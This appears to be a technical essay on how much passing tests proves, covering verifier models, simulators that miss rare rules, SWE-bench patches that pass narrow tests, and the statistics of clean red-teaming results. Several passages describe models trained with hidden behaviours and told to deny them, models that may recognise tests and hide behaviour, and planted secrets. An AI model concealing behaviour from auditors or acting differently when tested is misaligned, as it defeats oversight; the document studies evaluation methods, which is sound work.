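Developers often use tests to decide whether a verifier's model of a system is accurate. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026), an AI agent edits a verifier's model of network behaviour until the model agrees with a reference system on every scenario in a collection. The paper notes that this certifies the model only on those scenarios, so a second agent keeps looking for new ones. A proof about a network that uses the resulting model could therefore be wrong if the model is inaccurate in a scenario that wasn't tested.

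The specification can also be too weak. A traffic light stuck on red satisfies "the light always returns to red", so it would pass the check in the first example.

Finally, the checker may have bugs. CEGAR is one technique that tools in the software verification competition use, and Beyer and Strejček report how often the leading tools were wrong in 2026. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C programs, correctly proved 11,686 programs and wrongly "proved" 3, or about one wrong proof for every 3,900 correct ones. The rate could be higher on unfamiliar programs, because the competition's tasks are public and teams can fix errors during a training phase. UAutomizer also gave no verdict on more than half of the tasks.

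### Which results transfer to the real system

If a check on an over-approximation finds no counterexample, that result is conclusive, but any counterexample it does find may not be real. The opposite is true of an *under-approximation*, which contains only some of the real behaviours.

| Kind of model | No counterexample in it | A counterexample in it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation: every real behaviour and possibly more (the merged traffic light, a function's contract) | The real system has none either | It may be spurious, so test it on the real system |
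| Under-approximation: only some real behaviours (test runs, red-teaming) | The real system may still have one | The real system has it too |

Grumberg describes a method that uses both kinds at once, in an abstract model with two types of transition. A *may* transition exists if at least one state in a group can make the move, and a *must* transition exists only if every state in the group can. For the merged light, red to go is a must transition, while go to go is only a may transition, because green can make that move and yellow can't. The model therefore proves that the light can leave red. Ordinary CEGAR can't prove this, because it is a claim that a run exists. For "the light always returns to red", the method returns "indefinite" and refines the model. Its three possible answers, true, false and indefinite, correspond to proved, refuted and unresolved.

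Red-teaming belongs in the second row of the table. Every conversation in a red-team session is something the AI model did, so a harmful reply is a real failure and needs no test for spuriousness, although someone may still have to check the grader's judgement. But the session contains only a tiny share of the conversations the model could have. If no conversation in the session was harmful, Theorem 1 gives no reason to think the others are harmless, because it requires an over-approximation, which is an abstract model that includes every real behaviour. A collection of transcripts isn't one, though researchers can build over-approximations of some neural networks.

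Testing a system with weakened safeguards, as Shah and colleagues propose, combines features of both rows. If the safeguards only ever block replies, the weakened system can do everything the released one can and more, which makes it an over-approximation. A successful attack on it may therefore be spurious, so the team has to repeat the attack with the full safeguards in place. If the team had checked everything the weakened system can do and found no successful attack, that result would also hold for the released system. But the team only sampled its behaviour, so the claim about the released system remains unresolved.

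## Experiments in which the right answer is known

When a red team finds nothing, usually nobody learns later whether the claim about the model was true. To measure how often a test accepts something faulty, a researcher needs another way to tell which accepted candidates are faulty. The researcher can build a small world and write its rules, or take code that has passed its tests and examine it much more thoroughly.

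### A cart and a wall

In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a language model writes a simulator, a program that predicts how a physical system will respond to an action. A second program, the planner, tries many sequences of actions in the simulator and carries out the most promising one in the true system. The true system is itself a short program, so Aguilar Martín can compare any simulator with it at any point.

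The simplest system is a cart on a line. It starts near position 0, and the planner pushes it left or right at each of 80 steps. The planner earns about 0.3 points per step when the cart is left of −6 and about 1 point per step when it is right of 12. A wall stands between the start and position 12, for example at position 8, and a cart that would reach or pass the wall stops there. The planner therefore can't get the larger reward and does best by going left.

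The language model receives the equations of motion and records of 40 runs with random pushes. In the main experiment, the written description leaves out the wall, so the model can learn about it only from runs that hit the wall. The model's simulator passes if it reproduces every step of the 40 runs to within a billionth. If it fails, the model receives the mismatches and tries again. This is a CEGIS loop with random sampling as the checker.

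### The chance that every run misses

Let r be the probability that one random run hits the wall at least once. A run misses with probability 1 − r, so if the runs are independent, N of them all miss with probability (1 − r)^N. This formula is exact, and it holds for any event that either happens or doesn't in a run.

| Position of the wall | Chance that one run hits it (r) | Chance that 40 runs all miss | Chance that 100 runs all miss |
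|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1352 | 0.3% | less than 0.001% |
| 6 | 0.0439 | 17% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 91% | 79% |

With the wall at 10, a tester would need about 1,250 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. N has to count whole runs because each step in a run depends on the one before, so the 3,200 steps in the 40 runs are not independent chances to hit the wall. If the tester used the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, the chance of missing the wall would still be a product, but r alone would no longer determine its factors.

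Aguilar Martín checked the formula with a hand-written simulator that has no wall. With the wall at 8, it passed 66.7% of 300 separate 40-run tests. The table predicts 63%, and a second estimate of r predicts 66%.

Stricter scoring doesn't help. Varying the permitted error from a billionth to 0.3 barely changed how often the test caught the missing wall, because the simulator is exactly right until the cart reaches the wall and badly wrong once it does. The same test always rejected a simulator with twice the correct drag, an error that was present everywhere but didn't make the planner perform worse. It was poor at detecting the missing wall, an error that showed up rarely but was ruinous.

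### What the language models wrote

When the description included the wall, two sizes of GPT-5.4 (the paper's "GPT-5.x") wrote a correct simulator on the first attempt in all 40 draws. When the description omitted the wall, the result depended on the sample. Twenty distinct samples with the wall at 8 contained no run that hit it. All 20 led to an accepted simulator without a wall, and the planner using it drove the cart into the wall in every episode, where the cart stayed. A pendulum with a hard stop gave the same result on all 15 distinct samples in which no run hit the stop.

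Even a more capable model could not have avoided this by studying the sample. A simulator with a wall at 8 and one with no wall make identical predictions for every recorded step, so no score based on those steps can distinguish them. A model could still guess that there is a wall, but it could not work out the wall's position from the data.

When the sample contained the event, the models usually learned the rule, writing it exactly in 105 of 111 draws on the cart and the pendulum. In two of the six failures, the simulator stopped the cart only under conditions like those in the sample, such as a slow approach, and the test rejected it. In the other four, the simulator had the correct stop for the pendulum plus an invented one on the opposite side, and the test accepted it because no sampled run went there. The 111 draws came from only 36 random streams, so they are weaker evidence than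 111 independent draws would be.

The models failed on regions in a plane, a task in which a moving object sticks when it enters a patch and the simulator needs the patch's shape, size and location. They recovered the rule in none of the 156 draws whose samples showed a patch, whether the patches were round or square, and tripling the budget with extra guidance did not help. They often replaced a disc with a straight boundary. GPT-5.4 inferred the radius in all 20 draws when it was given the shape and the centre, but succeeded in none when it was given only the shape. A three-line curve fit recovered both the centre and the radius from 12 of the same 20 samples.

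These are mostly failures to build a simulator and should not be counted as wrong acceptances. In the main experiment with round patches, 76 of the 80 samples showed at least one patch, and the test rejected all 76 simulators built from them. It accepted the other four, whose samples had missed both patches, and those four led the planner into a patch.

### A board game with a rare rule

Wrong acceptance also occurs without physics. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), Aguilar Martín found it in a small chess variant with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if nobody has won after 100 moves. The rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent players, who survive long enough for it to apply.

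GPT-5.4-mini wrote simulators of a game from 40 random games and a description that omitted one rule. Nine of the 20 simulators passed the test, all of them written from samples in which the omitted rule had never decided a game. Planners using these nine scored 34.5% against an opponent with the true rules, where an equal match gives about 50%. When the sample did show the rule, the model failed to learn it, and the test rejected every simulator. A hand-written simulator without the rule agreed with the true game on more than 98% of the states its planner visited, so average agreement over states barely revealed the error.

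The same work contains evidence in favour of sampled tests. On several small games with complete descriptions, every simulator that passed was also right on essentially all the positions the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín then took one simulator that had passed a test of 40 random games, checked it on all 5,478 reachable positions, and found no error that could affect play. Because the second check was exhaustive, it proved there was no such error, whereas the random games had provided only evidence of this.

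A checker that finds a counterexample to every wrong answer removes the problem. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, asked language models to infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. An algorithm can decide whether two such patterns describe the same set, so their checker approves only correct answers. On the hardest problems in two collections, feedback from this checker and a workflow for using it raised the success rate from 3.2% to 38.1% in one and from 38.9% to 74.1% in the other.

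### Why the planner finds what the test missed

With the wall at 8, about one random run in 90 hits it, while the planner with the faulty simulator hits it every time. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. The simulator omits the wall and predicts 8.31 points over the next 40 steps for going right and 5.70 for going left, so the planner goes right. An error that made going right look worse than it is would have had no effect, because the planner would have gone left anyway. Picking the highest prediction therefore favours plans whose value the simulator overstates. Random tests find an error in proportion to how often random runs reach it, regardless of how good it makes a plan look.

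The planner can lose score only if it consults the simulator where the simulator is wrong. Otherwise it gets the same answers as it would from a correct simulator and takes the same actions. Aguilar Martín uses this to prove that the loss, as a share of the possible range of scores, is at most the probability that the planner consults the simulator in the faulty region during an episode. The planner compares about 200 plans of 40 steps each before every move, so it consults the simulator roughly 640,000 times per episode, and many of those plans run through the missing wall.

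The 40-run test does provide a guarantee near the starting position. If the simulator and the true system both respond gradually to small changes, agreement at one point limits how far they can differ nearby. The runs near the start are close enough together to rule out, with at least 95% confidence, a gradual error as large as the one the missing wall causes. However, only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries fell in that region. The guarantee also can't cover the wall itself, because the cart's speed drops to zero abruptly there.

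The harm from this error depends on the planner. A second planner, which repeatedly narrows its search around its best plans so far, rarely simulated crossing the wall, and its performance on the cart did not suffer. But it had no information about the wall, and the same limited search could make it miss a real reward far away. The first planner could recover by comparing each prediction with what happened and avoiding plans that crossed the point of failure. On the cart and the pendulum, it needed only one collision to recover. With the most distant round patches, it still got stuck in 7 of 20 episodes.

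### Testing on the same data or on fresh data

In these experiments, the acceptance test reused the 40 runs from which the model had built the simulator. If none of those runs hits the wall, a simulator without a wall is certain to pass, so the test adds no protection beyond what the sample already gave. A faulty simulator passes with probability (1 − r)^40, where r is the probability that a run hits the wall.

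Suppose that the tester instead draws 40 fresh runs for the acceptance test. A simulator built from wall-free runs now passes only if the fresh runs miss the wall too. The two samples are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

(1 − r)^40 × (1 − r)^40 = (1 − r)^80

In general, the exponent is the number of runs used for building plus the number used for testing. The result assumes that a sample without the wall always yields a simulator without one, and that such a simulator fails exactly when a fresh run hits the wall. Both assumptions held in every case Aguilar Martín checked. At r = 0.0114, using fresh runs reduces the chance of this outcome from 63% to 40%. In 40 distinct pairs of samples, the measured rates were 50% and 25%, lower than predicted, but the differences could be due to chance.

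The reduction comes from having 80 runs instead of 40. Giving the model all 80 at the start would leave the same chance of a sample that never shows the wall. Fresh data also exposes simulators that fit their own sample but are wrong. Of 650 simulators that perfectly matched the data they were built from, 40 failed on fresh runs, 39 of them only at a wall, stop or patch. That 6% is not a general error rate, because the 650 include many simulators whose writers had been told every rule.

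Fresh data from the same source can miss the same cases. Of 60 simulators built from samples that missed the event, 25 also passed the test on fresh data. So did three of the four pendulum simulators with an invented stop, which then passed another 100 runs. Only a check on a grid of positions, speeds and actions revealed the invented stop in those three.

### Code that had already passed its tests

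Studies of AI-written code provide error rates for tests that people rely on. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported issues from real Python projects. An AI agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes tests that the agent never sees.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. A language model wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed the tests, then added tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the accepted patches. The top agent fell to fifth place, with its score dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%.

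One issue concerned how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which requires the password to be text. The official solution converts it to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A test with a number as the password rejects them. In the formula, r was zero for this error under the original tests, and any number of further tests with text passwords would also have missed it.

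Those tests accepted wrong patches because they were narrow. Developers wrote them to check one particular fix, not to tell every correct patch from every wrong one. Reuse doesn't explain the wrong acceptances, because the agents hadn't seen the tests, although some may have been in a model's training data.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) searched for counterexamples to each accepted patch individually. Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the benchmark's tests for 425 of the 500 issues (85.0%). For each of these patches, another language model searched for a test that the official patch passes and the new one fails. It found none for 291 patches, or 58.2% of the 500 issues. The search therefore overturned 134 of the 425 accepted patches, or 31.5%. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, which is 134 divided by all 500 issues.

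It is less certain that all 134 are wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that two correct patches may handle an unspecified input differently, so a difference from the official patch is a reason to look closer but does not prove an error. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid rejecting correct patches by writing alternatives that should count as correct and loosening any test that rejected one, but language models judged which alternatives qualified. Wu and colleagues also warn against pooling rates from studies with different candidates and rules. The 19.8% comes from testing 30 agents' patches with one set of stronger tests per issue, while the 31.5% comes from one model's patches, each tested by a search aimed at that patch.

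Ma and colleagues also tested proof by writing a formal specification for each issue and having the model prove a version of its code against it. With the specification supplied, the share of patches passing the benchmark's tests rose from 85.0% to about 95%, and nearly all of those also had a proof. The team did not put these patches through the search that had overturned the others, so the figures don't show how many would have survived it. When the model had to write its own specification, it solved no more issues than before. Only 56% of the specifications written in a separate trial passed an audit, and most of those that failed left part of the required behaviour unconstrained.

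### From a wall to "harmless"

The simulator results come from one author, who designed the systems so that random runs would rarely reach the fault and a planner would seek it out. They show that a clean result can be this misleading, but not how often real systems contain faults of this kind. The formula gives the exact chance of a miss once r is known. The cart, the pendulum and the patches are also small and, unlike a language model, deterministic once the starting position and the pushes are fixed.

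The code studies use realistic tasks, but their right answers are less certain. An official patch shows one acceptable behaviour, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some issue reports are too vague to determine what the code should do. Still, a disputed patch involves a few functions, and a reviewer can usually run the code and compare the result with the request.

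An error rate of 20% or 30% for code tests can't be carried over to red-teaming, because "harmless" has no official patch and no single line of code, like the missing wall, that a tester could look for in a model that has passed red-teaming. Training known faults into models, as in the small-scope test for prompts, would come closer to measuring red-teaming's error rate, but the result would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

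## Fixed test sets: how much a clean result proves

The formula for the missing wall starts from a known failure rate and gives the chance that every run misses the fault. A red-teamer whose tests found nothing has to reason in the other direction, from the clean result to an unknown failure rate. This is easiest with a fixed test set, a list of prompts written in advance that every model receives in the same form. AdvBench, one of the most widely used, contains 520 harmful requests.

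### The highest failure rate that fits a clean result

A *trial* is the unit that the tester repeats independently, usually one prompt in a fixed test set. A model that fails each trial with probability p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. If the model fails 1% of the time, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts in a test set, so a clean result is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate. If it fails 0.1% of the time, that chance is 59%, so the same result is little evidence against a 0.1% rate.

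By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is close to 3/n. For 520 clean prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. If all were clean, the limit would be 0.14%, or one in 701.

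In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without injuring anyone can rule out only injury rates above about 3%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.57%, 95% of such tests would turn up at least one failure. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test. The limit isn't an estimate of the rate either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard interval for a sample with no harmful outputs starts at zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits to be cautious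 can backfire in later decisions. For example, a developer who took 3% as the actual failure rate of a model that had no failures on 100 prompts might reject it in favour of one known to fail 2% of the time.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often a sample misses failures. They planted secrets in language models and ran every one of 4,096 prompts in a defined set, so they knew which models leaked. In 30 cases, at least one prompt brought out the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in an expected 41% of those cases. This is consistent with the formula, since 256 clean prompts put the upper limit on the leak rate at about 1.2%, or nearly 50 of the 4,096 prompts. Even when they ran every prompt, whether they found a leak in one of 48 fine-tuned cases depended on whether they sent the prompts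 in batches or singly.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software met the same limit decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

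They prefer to calculate the chance that the software will survive a further period of use. Suppose that it fails at a constant but unknown rate, that all rates seem equally plausible beforehand, and that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Averaging over the possible rates, weighted by how well each fits the clean run, gives the chance that it lasts another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours. The same ratio holds for longer periods, so it must run for a billion hours without failing before it has an even chance of surviving another billion.

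A strong prior belief could make up the difference, but it would have to supply nearly all the confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and there is time to test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins. A good track record doesn't justify that much confidence either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the ninth product still has a one-in-ten chance of falling short.

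People have since cited this work for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. By then, faster computers had made very long tests practical, and the main doubt had become whether people could trust the test equipment and the *oracle* that decides if each output is right. Similarly, running a million prompts through a language model is feasible, but a clean result means little if the prompts are near-copies of each other or if the judge misses harmful replies.

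### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper limit doesn't settle how much more confident a developer should be that the model is acceptable. Kaur approaches that question by comparing two kinds of model. An *elicitation rate* is the probability that one trial of a given procedure brings out the harmful behaviour from a given kind of model. Let q1 be the rate for an unacceptable model and q0 the rate for an acceptable one. Both depend on the prompts and the scoring as well as on the model. The unacceptable model comes through n trials clean with probability (1 − q1)^n and the acceptable one with probability (1 − q0)^n. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*:

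[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by a ratio, which is the chance of that result from an unacceptable model divided by its chance from an acceptable one. Suppose an unacceptable model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. The chance of 458 clean prompts is about 1% for the unacceptable model and 10% for the acceptable one, so the ratio is about one tenth. If the odds were even before the test, they are now about ten to one that the model is acceptable.

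If harm is ten times rarer, the test needs about ten times as many prompts. The table's column headings are failure rates of the unacceptable model. The first three rows are from Kaur, and the last applies the same formula to an acceptable model that never fails.

| What a clean result should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unacceptable model has less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
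| Tenfold shift, if an acceptable model fails half as often | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold shift, if an acceptable model fails half as often | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Tenfold shift, if an acceptable model never fails | 230 | 2,302 | 23,025 |

How far a clean result should shift the odds before a developer releases a model depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer who starts from even odds should release only when the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the model is acceptable. That takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur calculates that even with a budget of 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't double the odds once the unacceptable rate falls below about 0.0014%. That budget is an assumption, though, and nobody knows how often models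 produce the most catastrophic kinds of output.

The figures also depend heavily on what failure rate counts as acceptable. Kaur assumes half the unacceptable rate, because a 50% improvement is the most common claim in safety reports. If an acceptable model never fails, a shift of ten at the 1% rate takes 230 prompts (229 fall just short). That is about half the number needed under Kaur's assumption, because the required number is roughly 2.3 divided by the gap between the unacceptable and acceptable rates, and an acceptable rate of zero doubles that gap.

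Under the original assumption, a clean result on the 458-prompt test is good evidence, but nine out of ten acceptable models won't produce one and would be rejected by a developer who required it. A model that fails 0.5% of the time averages more than two failures in 458 prompts. Counting the failures and comparing the count with the number expected at each rate makes better use of the same test. Comparing two models directly takes many more prompts. Kaur calculates that each model needs about 3,700 for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

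### When one failure is weaker evidence than none

Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure, because the absence of harm is surprising if harm is common. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate would average about five failures, and a model with a 0.5% rate would average between two and three. Finding none is therefore quite strong evidence for the lower rate.

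But finding only one failure favours the better model too, because one is also fewer than the worse model would usually produce. To allow for it, the likelihood ratio gains a factor of q1/q0 and loses one clean trial:

(q1/q0) × [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^(n − 1)

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
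| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 times towards acceptable | 1.2 times towards unacceptable |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards unacceptable |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.9 times towards unacceptable |

With 520 prompts, a single failure counts against the model only if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%. At a 1% rate, where Kaur gives the clean result 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure, both results therefore count in the model's favor. The clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure only if the unacceptable rate is above about 0.13%, so it outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. For rarer harms, one failure shifts the odds against the model by up to a factor of two, while a clean result provides almost no evidence.

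This reasoning assumes that an acceptable model sometimes fails. If an acceptable model never fails, one confirmed failure shows that the tested model is unacceptable. Similarly, one confirmed success shows that a model is capable of something. If a procedure wrongly reports a success 5% of the time, a reproduced success raises the odds that the model is capable about twentyfold, while finding no success on prompts that rarely bring out the ability barely changes them.

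### Attacks that work on every model

A failed attack can be uninformative even when the attack has a high success rate. Suppose a procedure gets harmful output from 90% of unacceptable models and also from 90% of acceptable ones. It fails against 10% of each group, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and a failure against a new model is no evidence that the model is acceptable.

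If an attack procedure succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt shifts the odds ninefold (0.1/0.9) towards the model being acceptable. An attempt here is a whole attack campaign, however many prompts it uses. Kaur uses these invented success rates to argue that testers should look for procedures that separate the two kinds of model instead of just adding prompts. A passive test set would need roughly 4,400 prompts, all passed, to shift the odds as much if unacceptable models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%.

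Measuring q0 is hard because it requires models already known to be acceptable. A cautious calculation can use an upper limit on q0 instead. If the true q0 is lower, a clean result is more probable for an acceptable model, and the evidence is stronger than calculated.

### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a general account of when passing a test supports a claim. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, say that a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. Their example is a student who scores very high on an exam that hardly anyone could do well on without knowing the material. The score is good evidence that the student knows the material, because a student who didn't would probably have scored lower.

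When a test finds no failures, the severity with which the claim "the failure rate is below p" passes is the chance that n trials would have produced at least one failure if the rate were p, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n. After 520 clean prompts, "below 1%" passes with severity 99.5%, "below 0.57%" with 95%, and "below 0.1%" with only 41%. The 95% limit is therefore the lowest rate for which the claim reaches a severity of 95%. In terms of elicitation rates, severity is 1 − (1 − q1)^n, so an evaluator can't calculate how severe the test was without knowing q1.

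Mayo and Spanos also illustrate the mistake of ignoring this with a character named Ms Rosy. She gets a statistically insignificant result and infers that any increase in risk is tiny, although a result that insignificant would occur 84% of the time even if the increase were larger. A reader who concludes from 520 clean prompts that a model fails less than 0.01% of the time makes a worse version of her mistake, because a model that failed 0.01% of the time would pass all 520 prompts 95% of the time.

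Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues against relying on likelihood ratios alone, because evidence can strongly favour one hypothesis over another without testing either well if the two leave out other possibilities. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the likelihood ratio favouring "90% of swans are white" over it is infinite, but the swan does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90%.

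Red-team results are open to the same abuse. An evaluator who defines "unacceptable" as a 10% failure rate and "acceptable" as 0.5% needs only 23 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold toward "acceptable". Yet a model that fails 1% of the time would pass that test 79% of the time. Kaur's comparison of 1% with 0.5% has a milder form of the problem. A model with a 0.6% failure rate would produce 458 clean prompts nearly two thirds as often as a model with a 0.5% rate. Kaur asks evaluators to report the upper limit alongside the ratio, which shows that the test hasn't ruled out these intermediate rates.

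Severity can also be high when a clean result provides little or no evidence, which shows why q0 matters. The attack that works on 90% of all models would very probably have exposed an unacceptable one, so a model that withstands it seems to have passed a severe test. Mayo notes that she and Spanos have added a condition that excludes this case: the result must be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. But if the attack works on 90% of unacceptable models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt meets that condition and the severity is still 90%. The likelihood ratio is only two thirds, so the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 1.5.

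### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a model known to have the behaviour in question. The evaluator estimates q1 by running the full procedure on this model and counting how often it finds the behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to mice that medical researchers give a disease in order to test treatments. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build positive controls but almost never report the detection rate, and without it nobody can tell how much a clean result proves.

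At a minimum, a control shows whether a test could have failed. *Doc2Harness* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models build the software around a coding agent. One test checks whether that software stops the agent from using a link to read a file outside its workspace. The test could pass for the wrong reason, such as a broken link, so the control opens the same link by another route and checks that the file is readable. If the control fails, the benchmark counts the test as failed even if it appeared to pass.

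Estimating q1 takes more work, and the estimate varies greatly with the control. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which generates varied texts for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall and 86.6% on the models that were easiest to audit.

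Suppose an audit never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then raises the odds that a model lacks the hidden behaviour by a factor of 1.6 if q1 is 35.5%, and by 7.5 if q1 is 86.6%. q1 depends on the behaviour as well as the tool. With chat access alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. A clean audit would therefore raise those odds by a factor of 16 for the first behaviour and 1.4 for the second. An average over all the controls hides how little the audit establishes about some behaviours. Because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the benchmark provides no estimate of the false-alarm rate, q0.

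Sheshadri and colleagues could also make a behaviour harder to find by changing how they trained it. Models that learned it from written descriptions revealed it more often than models that learned it from example conversations. A developer who uses a model trained on descriptions as a control will therefore overestimate q1 for a fault that arose in some other way. The estimate will also be too high if the model under test recognises the test and hides the behaviour.

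A small test can be uninformative even when its positive controls succeed. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a study of physiological responses in which the positive controls worked and the main analysis found no effect. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect an effect of any plausible size. The controls showed only that the equipment could pick up a much more obvious signal. Similarly, if a red team finds the fault in a model that gives harmful answers to half of all prompts, that is little evidence that it would find a fault that appears once in 10,000 prompts.

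### Prompts that resemble each other

The calculations so far treat every prompt as an independent trial. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In the extreme case, where 520 prompts come from 52 templates and all ten versions of each always get the same response, the test provides only as much evidence as 52 independent prompts, and the limit rises from 0.57% to 5.6%.

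Statisticians usually adjust for partial similarity with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which reduces 520 prompts to an effective 274 and raises the limit to about 1.1%. Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide for clean results and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Under the beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate, the limit is about 0.8%. Both methods require the evaluator to know or assume ρ, which published reports almost never give.

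Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a related confusion. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported the number of prompts. That count supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw such a response. It doesn't give the share of responses that are more harmful than the refusal, although users receive individual responses.

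### Judges that miss harm

Most large tests rely on an automated judge, and judges differ widely in how many harmful responses they miss. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges from the research literature on the same model outputs. One of the researchers had labelled 1,040 of these by hand and found 48 harmful. A classifier from the HarmBench test set missed 21 of the 48, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. Llama Guard 3 missed only 3, but it also flagged 20 responses the researcher considered harmless.

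If a judge detects a share s of harmful responses, the measured rate is s times the true rate. Dividing the upper limit on the measured rate by s gives the upper limit on the true rate. For a clean result on 520 prompts, the limit rises from 0.57% to 0.61% with Llama Guard 3, 1.0% with the HarmBench classifier and 2.1% with the moderation tool.

These corrections are rough because they rest on one person's labels for two fairly old models under one type of attack. They also assume that a judge misses all kinds of harm equally often, which is false here. The moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. If a judge never catches some kind of harm, s is zero for that kind, and no number of clean prompts can put an upper limit on how often it occurs. The Django test that used only text passwords had the same defect.

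### Test prompts and real prompts

A clean result limits the failure rate only for prompts drawn from the same source as the test. Suppose a model fails on every Welsh prompt and no others, and the test set is entirely in English. The test will be clean however large it is, but the failure rate in use could be as high as 100%, depending on how many users write in Welsh. Kaur states formally that a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption linking the test prompts to the deployment prompts.

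One such assumption is that no prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate in the test. With c = 10, the limit from 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. Combining this with the corrections for prompts in families of ten and for the HarmBench classifier raises the limit to about 15%.

The assumption is hard to defend for current test sets. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries to chatbots, using two standard measures of textual similarity. Prompts within the same test set were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The two test sets were also about as far from each other as from the queries, so agreement between them can't replace a sample of real use. However, the queries came from ordinary users, while test sets of harmful requests are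 supposed to resemble what attackers send. No large public collection of real attacks exists to check whether they do.

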